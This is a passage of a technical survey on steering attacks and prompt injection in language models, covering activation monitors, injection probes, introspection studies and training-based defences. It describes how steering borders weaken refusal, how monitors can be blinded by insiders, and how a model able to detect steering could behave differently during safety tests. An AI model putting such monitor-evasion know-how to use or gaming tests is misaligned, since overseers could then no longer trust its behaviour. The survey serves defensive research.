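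The monitor did much better than the volunteers. Bissenali and colleagues calibrated it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by recording normal readings at the last token of the prompt, using borders with no steering effect, and allowing 5% false alarms. They then tested each steering border on 96 new prompts. A probe along the border's intended steering direction raised an alarm on 91–100% of prompts. For probes along random directions, the median was 6–49%, depending on the border. A border of random noise of the same size set off the probes on at most 7% of prompts, so the steering caused the alarms, not just the change to the picture.

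A probe based on the refusal direction also failed. It normally separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The border that weakened refusal reduced the AUROC to 0.55 by giving harmful requests readings like those of harmless ones. An operator using this probe to block harmful requests would have had almost no protection against that border.

A monitor's reading can also help to undo the steering. The researchers held the activation's component along the watched direction at its normal average, $m$:

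$$h' = h + (m - h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one. If a reading is normally 2 and a border raises it to 9, the formula subtracts 7 units along $\hat{v}$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The correction was applied at every layer, both while the model read the input and while it wrote the reply. With a border that gave the model an "evil" persona, the correction cut misaligned replies from 66.6% to 4.9%. With a border that made the model refuse ordinary questions about pictures, it raised accuracy from 4.2% to 57.8%, compared with 65.6% without steering. Correcting along the wrong direction left most of the border's effect in place.

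These results are strong, but they cover only one model with 7 billion parameters and a defender who already knew the direction. A simpler defence against these borders, which doesn't require knowing the direction, is to alter the picture slightly. Shifting it by up to two pixels removed most of the effect on refusal, and light random cropping did the same without a significant loss of accuracy. The researchers hadn't designed the borders to survive such changes, so this defence may fail against borders that are.

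### Detecting injections from activations

Prompt injection is a different problem for a monitor because the model processes the injected text normally, as part of its input. The monitor has to detect that text's effect on the activations.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked at where the last token of the prompt directs its attention. In some attention heads, the share going to the original instruction falls when the data contains an injection. Their detector averages this share over a set $S$ of such heads:

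$$\text{focus} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} A_k(\text{instruction})$$

Here $A_k$ is the total attention that head $k$ gives to the instruction's tokens. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is low. On two collections of short, single-turn attacks, the AUROC was 0.97–1.00 across five models.

Attention Tracker works much less well for agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, retested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks in which attacks arrive through tool results. Its average AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.97 on short attacks. Tool results are long and structured, and the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. In one model, attention to the user's task rose under attack in about 42% of heads, and Attention Tracker ignores such heads.

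Their replacement, AttnDA, uses every head and gives each one a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{\mu_k^{\text{attack}} - \mu_k^{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_k^{2,\,\text{attack}} + \sigma_k^{2,\,\text{clean}}}$$

The numerator is the difference in the head's average focus score, and the denominator is the sum of its variances. (The full version adds a small correction to prevent division by numbers near zero.) If the heads vary independently, this is the same idea as $\Sigma^{-1}v$ above. The AUROC rose to 0.94 with training examples from AgentDojo, but was only 0.62–0.65 with examples from the other collections. Kawasaki and Lee had just 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the detector clearly needs training examples from the setting where it will be used.

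*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the residual stream instead. It trains a linear classifier on 20,000 passages, half of which contain an added instruction. The classifier reads the last token's activation at the layer that worked best on held-out examples. The table gives the paper's average error rates for PIShield and four other detectors.

| Detector | What it reads | False alarms | Missed attacks |
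|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Activations | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| TaskTracker | Change in activations after reading outside data | 27.4% | 31.7% |
| Attention Tracker | Attention | 32.8% | 55.3% |
| PromptGuard | Text | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | Text | 0.7% | 70.2% |

The averages combine very different results for short and long texts. Attention Tracker raised no false alarms on four collections of short texts, but it flagged 98–99% of the clean passages in two collections of long texts.

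PIShield's low false-alarm rate may not hold for a real inbox. The classifier detects instructions in the data, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag legitimate ones. For example, an email asking to move a meeting could cause a false alarm. The clean test data consisted mainly of questions and reading passages, which contain few such requests.

### Probes that learn a shortcut

By 2026, probes seemed to work for agents as well. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They used eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. On attacks, system prompts and simulated applications not used in training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.934–0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46–0.59. The probes' scores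 are slightly inflated because the team chose the best layer for each model using the test data.

A probe can monitor an agent by reading the activations of a different model given the same text. When Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the text that other agents had processed, a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as the probe on each agent's own activations. A company that uses a closed model could therefore run a small open one alongside it as a monitor.

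*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) showed that such scores can be misleading. In the usual test, attacks appear at predictable points in a conversation and make tool results longer. A classifier that used seven position and length features, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98.

Harder comparisons for six open models used two kinds of example. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. At its default threshold, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes, even in applications it had been trained on. Adding both kinds to the training data and slightly changing the classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%.

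In applications that were new to the probe, the improved version flagged only 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes. But it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Some of the standard probe's apparent sensitivity came from flagging almost everything that looked like an instruction.

These errors matter because a probe is usually the first of two filters, and anything it flags goes to a slower check, such as another language model that reads the conversation. Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, and the improved one sent 74,000. If each check took one second, the total would be about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for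 the improved one.

A stricter threshold removes much of this difference. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 79%. Most of that gain came from the new classifier, which caught 91% when trained on the old data. In new applications, the improved probe caught 82% and the standard probe caught 80%.

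A simple classifier using only the text of the latest tool output distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the improved probe. However, its threshold transferred poorly to new applications, where it caught only 38% of successful attacks. An operator should therefore try a text filter first, then check whether reading activations adds enough to justify the extra work.

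Most of these probes detect whether an injection is present, not whether the model has obeyed it. *BASIS* (2026) trains separate probes for presence and obedience. Russinovich found with CounterSteer, a defence covered in a later section, that detecting a signal does not always make it possible to control it.

### A monitor has to know where to look

The image-border probe worked because the researchers knew which direction to watch. In the example with $\Sigma = 4I$, watching $u$ instead of $v$ multiplies the SNR by the cosine similarity between them. At a steering strength of 8, a similarity of 0.5 reduces the SNR from 4 to 2, and the monitor still catches 64% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. A random direction in 2,880 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02, which reduces the SNR to 0.08, and the monitor catches about 6% of cases, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

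The operator doesn't need the exact direction. In the border study, probes for one persona often detected borders made for another, because the directions had cosine similarities of 0.12–0.48. Watching a few dozen directions for behaviours an attacker is likely to want could therefore cover many related ones. Each extra direction adds false alarms unless the operator tightens its threshold.

An alternative is to measure how unusual the whole activation is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

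$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Computing $D^2$ doesn't require knowing the steering direction, but ordinary variation in every dimension adds noise. Under the Gaussian assumption, $D^2$ averages 2,880 in a space with 2,880 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 76. Steering adds the square of the SNR to this average. An SNR of 4 therefore adds only 16, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be nearly impossible to detect from one activation.

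Real failures may change activations more than this, or in more directions. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a benchmark of seven kinds of model failure on which Mahalanobis distance was the strongest simple method overall. The paper's own detector is a compromise that applies the distance to readings along the refusal direction at several layers and tokens. With 20 independent readings, the standard deviation of $D^2$ would be about 6 instead of 76, so a change of 16 would stand out if it appeared in those readings.

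Attackers who know how a monitor works can weaken it. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that the standard injection benchmarks can give a false sense of security because they use only fixed attacks.

### Who controls the monitor

A monitor is no use if an attacker who alters the activations can also alter its readings. Someone who can only send an email or a picture has no access to the server, so the operator can monitor their input with some confidence. An insider who controls the serving software could switch the monitor off or feed it ordinary activations. A malicious steering plug-in might be able to do the same.

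While the model reads the prompt, a monitor at layer 10 can't detect a vector added at layer 20, because the vector doesn't change activations at earlier layers. The operator also has to record the normal activations on a trusted copy of the model. If someone is already steering the model during the recording, the steered activations become the baseline, and the monitor won't raise an alarm while that steering continues.

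## Models that notice or resist being steered

Users can't put a monitor on a provider's server, but they can ask the model whether anyone is steering it. That helps only if the answer depends on what is happening in the model's activations. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by steering models and asking them about it. They have also tested whether a steered model can return to the user's question on its own.

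### Asking a model about injected concepts

Anthropic published the first of these tests in October 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for one of 50 random words, such as "dust" or "poetry". Each vector was the model's activation on a request to talk about that word, minus its average activation on requests about other words.

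A report counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something and then named the concept. If the order didn't matter, a model steered towards "dust" could succeed by talking about dust and then inferring from its own text that someone was steering it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best layer and steering strength. The deployed models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without steering.

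The model usually did not report weak steering, and very strong steering made it ramble about the injected concept. In one trial where the injected word was "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

Asking several times wouldn't fully fix the low success rate, because the model failed to detect some concepts even at injection strengths that were enough for others. The user also has to suspect steering and describe it to the model. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

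### The same test on open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4–54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 4–32%. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one.

The models were much worse at naming the concept, with at most 14% of replies correct at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it. A user warned this way would learn little about what the steering was for.

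*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this works in Gemma3-27B. Some features in the later layers push the model towards answering "no" to questions like Lindsey's. An injected vector activates many weaker features in the layers just after the injection, and together these suppress the "no" features. Resetting the strongest "no" features to their unsteered values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

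The ability to detect injections seems to come from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before any assistant training, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model, has public snapshots from each stage of training. After training to imitate good answers, it still couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from those without one, but it could after preference training.

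Models may also be able to detect more than ordinary questions reveal. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Removing this direction also weakens refusal of harmful requests, so it would be a poor choice for a deployed model. A safer option was a constant vector trained to bring out accurate reports. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on 100 concepts kept out of its training, with no false alarms.

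Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with steering and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the probability rose to 39.9% with steering and 0.8% without. The signal was much clearer in the middle layers, but the last two or three layers weakened it before it reached the output.

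The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, cutting its accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. No single way of asking works on every model, so a user who gets a "no" can't tell if the service is not steering the model or if the question failed to reveal it.

### Other explanations for a "yes"

Steering can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that this bias explained all the apparent success in its yes-or-no test, including a setting with 97.3% accuracy. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same for small models.

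This bias doesn't explain every result. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald used stranger questions that resembled the real one. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the real question more often than to either of these, so some detection remains after allowing for the bias. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

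Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect changes to their activations or react to anything unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

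Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports aren't good evidence of introspection. A general detector of unusual states could still be useful against covert steering, but it would also respond to harmless causes, such as a system prompt that gives the model an eccentric character.

A model can also fail to report steering that clearly affects it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still read it from the activations where the answer formed. They could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, none of the ways they asked produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

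Someone with access to a model's activations has better ways to detect steering than asking the model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trained a decoder model to describe another model's activations, and the decoder named injected concepts much more often than the steered model did.

### Training models to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa, whose detectability formula appears in the previous section, trained models to detect steering instead of relying on the models' existing abilities. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using contrastive vectors for 500 concepts at six steering strengths.

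In half of the detection examples, the researchers injected a concept and the model had to name it. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the prompt. The rest contained either random noise or no injection, and the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities.

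The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts when tested on 121 concepts that weren't in the training data. Before training, it had detected 7.9%. Five of the seven models detected more than 85%, while DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 8B detected 50% and 43%. Detection rose sharply with injection strength. Gemma 2 9B detected 0% at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

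No model raised a false alarm on clean inputs in the main test, but its 125 clean trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%. In a smaller test of different injection positions on Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 4–6%. Text could also mislead the trained model. Gemma's success rate fell to 70% when the system prompt set up a conversation about one concept and the researchers injected another.

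The biggest weakness is that the training covered only one kind of vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts in other ways and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected 64–96% of vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or higher to the kind used in training, but only 1–9% of those below 0.3. It had learned to recognise particular directions rather than steering in general, so it can miss steering along other directions, as a monitor that checks the wrong direction would.

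### How different vectors become one signal

A trained model has to turn thousands of possible vectors into the same answer, "yes". To see how, the researchers ran Gemma with and without each injection and subtracted the activations at every layer:

$$\Delta_c^{(\ell)} = h_{\text{steered},c}^{(\ell)} - h_{\text{clean},c}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $c$ is the concept and $\ell$ is the layer. The detection direction is the average of these differences at the last layer, 41, over the training concepts. For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity with this direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, the injection layer, to about 0.75 at layer 41. The rise was gradual, and no single layer accounted for it.

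A two-dimensional example shows how one matrix can do this. Suppose the later layers multiply any injected vector by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are at right angles. A matrix that maps them to $(1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1)$ raises their cosine similarity to 0.99, so a single readout along $(1, 1)$ can detect both. The same matrix maps $(1, -1)$ to $(0.1, -0.1)$, which is at right angles to $(1, 1)$, so the readout gives zero. A model with this mechanism would detect many new vectors and miss others completely.

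In Gemma, a matrix plus a constant offset predicted the change at layer 41 with a cosine similarity of 0.85 on held-out concepts, compared with 0.44 for rescaling the injected vector and 0.31 for a constant prediction. The 0.31 is hard to reconcile with the 0.75 above, because the best constant should be close to the average change that defines the detection direction.

The causal test is more convincing. The researchers skipped the layers in between and added the predicted change directly at layer 41. The model then reported an injection with probability 0.503, almost the same as with ordinary steering (0.502). Adding the original concept vector at that layer gave only 0.326. Gemma transformed injected vectors in a similar way before fine-tuning, but the result pointed in a different direction that didn't trigger a report in the trained model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed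 the direction that an existing transformation produces.

### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models that detect steering also resist it. They steered five of the models towards a specific wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. The table compares how often each model detected injected concepts with how often steering produced the intended wrong answer, averaged over six strengths.

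| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Steered to wrong answer before training | Steered to wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

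Every model became easier to steer after training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the difference arises because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and the test doesn't count a garbled reply as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, but their fluent replies disproportionately gave the wrong answer, which suits a covert attacker better than a garbled reply would.

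Detection training also made Qwen 2.5 32B less safe. Without steering, the original model complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests and the trained model with 23%. Under the strongest steering towards compliance, the rates were 19% and 55%. Steering therefore added 18 points to the original model's rate and 32 to the trained model's, so the trained model's higher starting rate explains only part of the gap under steering.

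The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the mechanism that produces the report doesn't feed back into the rest of the computation, so nothing counteracts the steering. The other is that fine-tuning for any purpose can weaken refusal and factual recall. Testing a control model with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning would help to distinguish between them.

General abilities also declined, though less in the Qwen models. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on a set of school maths problems. Scaling the fine-tuning change down to 70% of its size raised these scores to 67.0% and 66.5%, but reduced detection from 95% to 77%.

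These drawbacks make the method a poor choice for a model that serves users. The fine-tuning is a small, removable add-on, so an operator could load it only to run checks. But an operator with that much control could also use the activation monitors described earlier, which leave the model unchanged.

### Restarting in the middle of a reply

Some models resist steering without being specially trained to do so. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them along an unrelated SAE feature. They set each feature's steering strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for answering the question.

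In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with an explanation of probability, although the steering was still on. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

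Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and in 3.8% the final attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models (2 to 27 billion parameters) improved after a restart in less than 1% of trials. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the behaviour wasn't specific to SAE features.

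Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its rate of successful restarts to 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped with or without the instruction, so the instruction made the model try more often but did not improve its attempts. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had the same limitation.

### Noticing bad text and resisting the push

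A restart might mean that the model detected the steering vector, or only that it read its own off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the openings of steered replies to an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B as if it had written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of trials, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% with steering on. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes the correction harder.

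The next experiment tested why the model stays on topic afterwards. A few relevant sentences could keep the rest of the reply relevant without any resistance to the vector. The team took 447 replies that had improved after a restart and compared three conditions, all with steering on:

| What the model continued from | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 8.7 |
| A relevant passage as long as the model's corrected text | 30.4 |
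| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

The relevant passage raised the score by about 22 points and the model's own restart raised it by 46, so relevant text explains roughly half of the recovery. The wording of a correction could explain some of the rest, because admitting a mistake may keep the model on topic better than an ordinary passage would. The team also selected these 447 replies because their corrections had worked, but did not select the continuations of the relevant passages for success. The remaining half of the effect is therefore weaker evidence of resistance than it seems.

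The team also found 26 SAE features that differed in strength between relevant and irrelevant answers. Switching them off reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8% of trials, while switching off similar random features gave a rate of 4.2%. These features contribute to self-correction, but most of it remains without them.

These results offer little protection against covert steering. McKenzie and colleagues chose concrete features because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. A reply that slightly favours one brand contains no off-topic passage for the model to notice. If the model does restart its answer, though, the user can see it, which makes concealment harder.

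### Training against changed activations

A developer can also train a model to behave well while its activations are being disturbed. Latent adversarial training, an approach from 2024, looks for the disturbance $\delta$ that does the most damage, then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to produce the right reply anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\bigl(f_\theta(h + \delta),\, y\bigr)$$

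Here $h$ is the activation, $f_\theta$ is the rest of the model, $y$ is the desired reply (such as a refusal), and the loss $L$ measures how far the output is from $y$. Training covers only disturbances up to size $\epsilon$.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) tested latent adversarial training on Llama 2 7B by removing refusal directions. The resulting model resisted better than models with other safety training when the direction came from a different model, but was more vulnerable when the direction came from its own activations. The training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, so removing the right one did more damage. The defence is therefore weakest against people with white-box access, who can compute that direction and are best placed to steer the model.

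Later work tries to spread refusal out. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training a model on refusals with many different openings can make removing a single refusal direction less effective. The paper measures the spread with the stable rank, which is calculated from the strengths $\sigma_i$ of a set of activations along its main directions, with $\sigma_1$ the largest:

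$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

If two directions have squared strengths of 9 and 1, the stable rank is about 1.1, and removing the stronger one removes 90% of the total. If both are 5, the stable rank is 2, and removing one leaves half. A higher stable rank helps against an attack on one direction, but it doesn't show that the model would withstand the removal of several.

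Written reasoning can have a similar effect without any such training, since Yang and colleagues found that it disrupts simple steering of refusal.

A model trained in any of these ways needs a test for excessive refusal, as a repaired steering vector does. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares the steering robustness of different training methods, includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests more directly. It subtracts the direction associated with its defence from the trained model's activations to see whether refusals disappear, and adds the direction to the original model to see whether harmless requests start to fail. The results only partly carried over between models, and the number of false refusals varied.

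### Resistance to useful steering

Developers and researchers also use steering for safety, and some defences against prompt injection rely on it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering. Training a model to ignore a malicious plug-in could also make it ignore a correction from its developer.

Models that detect steering could also undermine safety tests. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so researchers steer them to act as though they were in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that a model able to detect this steering could adjust its behaviour in response, which would make the test result misleading. Their models learned to detect steering after four passes through a modest training set, so the ability isn't hard to acquire.

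A developer might try to build approved controls into the model during its original training, as *Steerable by Design* (2026) does. In tests on 50 concepts, however, subtracting a concept's direction from the activations weakened this built-in steering about as much as it weakened ordinary steering.

So far, the conflict between resistance and safety steering is mostly a prediction. McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards irrelevant topics and left steering towards honesty or harmful content for future work. If resistance does interfere, an instruction like their self-monitoring prompt would be easier to manage than a change to the weights, because the developer can remove the prompt before a test, although so can anyone else who can edit the system prompt.

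## Defences against prompt injection

A defence against prompt injection has to stop the agent from doing the attacker's task while still letting it finish the user's. For example, an agent that never reads email is safe from instructions injected through email, but it can't summarise the user's inbox.

Researchers report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with the defence switched on, alongside the attack success rate. Some also report how many of the user's tasks the agent completes under attack, but that figure can mislead because the agent may carry out the attacker's task in the same run. If it completes the user's task in 80 of 100 attacked runs and also completes the attacker's in 25 of those 80, only 55 runs were both useful and safe.

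| What the defence changes | How it works | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Training on examples of attacks | Anyone who can fine-tune the model | Training, and some rejection of useful data |
| The model's activations | Steering while the model runs | Anyone who runs a model with open weights | Less accurate work on the steered text |
| The software around the model | Rules limit what the model's output can cause | Anyone who builds an agent, even on a closed model | Fewer completed tasks and more computation |

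### Training a model to keep to the user's task

SecAlign, a method from 2025, trains a model on pairs of replies to an input $x$ that contains an injection. The preferred reply $y^+$ does the user's task, and the rejected reply $y^-$ obeys the injection. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-z}), \qquad z = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

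Here $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives a reply, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The two models are identical at the start of training, so $z = 0$ and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, then with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22.

A model trained this way can learn to reject the style of the injections in its training data and still miss others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, SecAlign's successor, on Qwen3-4B. Fixed attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, and adaptive attacks 12.5%. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 standard attacks to be less conspicuous without changing the attacker's goal, the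 position of the text or the target tool. Meta-SecAlign failed against 3 of the original attacks and 10 of the rewritten ones.

Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't necessarily help. In a pilot, He and colleagues added attacks written by a model that was rewarded only when its attacks succeeded. Most of the new attacks followed two templates, and the defended model's failure rate on an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

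RETA relies on the user's request, the only thing the attacker can't reword. Before each tool call, the model writes a short piece of reasoning. This reasoning should point out any attempt in the latest tool result to redirect the agent, and it should justify the planned call from the user's task alone.

RETA's training has two stages. In the first, an attacker model writes injections against an undefended copy of the target model and is rewarded for variety as well as success. In the second, the defended model works through tasks containing these injections. It receives a reward of 1 if the attacker's task fails, 1 if the user's task succeeds, and up to 1 for reasoning that passes a judge model's two checks.

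The training compares several attempts at the same task. It puts each reward on a common scale before adding them up:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{j,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{j,k}$ is attempt $j$'s score on reward $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward across the attempts, and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose four attempts score $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ for safety and usefulness. Adding the raw scores would rate the first three equally. With equal weights, the formula gives −0.42, −0.42, −0.73 and 1.58. The unsafe attempt comes last because more attempts were safe than useful. The full method rescales these totals again across the training batch.

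He and colleagues then ran six kinds of adaptive attack, none of which had access to the model's weights. On average, the attacks succeeded against RETA in 2.9% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% for the undefended models. Each attack covered only 40 cases per model, so RETA's rates come from 7 and 9 successful attacks in 240 cases. Meta-SecAlign allowed 30 and 12. RETA's advantage over Meta-SecAlign is clear on the Qwen model, but on the Llama model it could be chance.

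The Qwen model also completed fewer of users' tasks under adaptive attack with RETA (55.8%) than with Meta-SecAlign (69.2%). In some failures with RETA, the model treated all outside data as unsafe, including data the user had asked it to use. In others, it correctly described an instruction as untrusted but then carried it out, so someone reading only its reasoning would have thought the defence had worked.

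### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

RETA's attacker trains against an undefended model. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker and defender train against each other. CoER's attacker can place text in several tool results during one task and change later text after seeing what the agent did.

Training starts by fine-tuning the attacker on examples of successful attacks. Both models then learn by trial and error, sometimes facing earlier versions of their opponent so that the defender doesn't forget old attacks. The defender's reward is

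$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{task completed, attack failed} \\ -0.2 & \text{task not completed, attack failed} \\ -1 & \text{attack succeeded} \end{cases}$$

An agent that refuses every task earns −0.2. Suppose an agent that attempts a task either gets hijacked, with probability $p$, or finishes safely, and so earns $1 - 2p$ on average. Attempting the task then earns more on average than refusing whenever $p$ is below 60%. Blanket refusal is therefore a poor strategy, but the reward alone also favours some quite dangerous attempts.

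In the last stage, the trained attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Automatic checks select the runs that were both safe and complete, and the defender trains on 5,760 such runs as demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 1,187 adaptive cases with Qwen3.5-9B as the defender. Attack success fell from 41.3% to 25.8% after the two models had trained against each other, and to 0.2% after the demonstrations. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%, and benign utility didn't fall. Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, but training the models against each other also helped. When the team gave the original model the same number of demonstrations collected under the trained attackers, 6.0% of attacks still succeeded.

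The 0.2% success rate is for one attacker making one attempt per case, and that attacker came from the same training process as the defence. When four of the trained attackers made two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the success rate fell from 37.4% to 14.1%. I think the AgentLAB figure is the better guide to how the defence would perform against an attacker from outside its training process.

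Some larger models were about as robust without CoER. In a single run of the main test, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 0.4% on GLM-5.2. CoER brings a small model close to that level, partly by copying GLM-5.2.

### CounterSteer

Training changes the weights, so it can affect every reply. CounterSteer, which Russinovich published in September 2026, steers the model only where it reads tool results, without changing the weights. The hypothesis is that when a model treats retrieved text as an instruction, its activations over that text shift along a particular direction. Finding this direction takes five steps.

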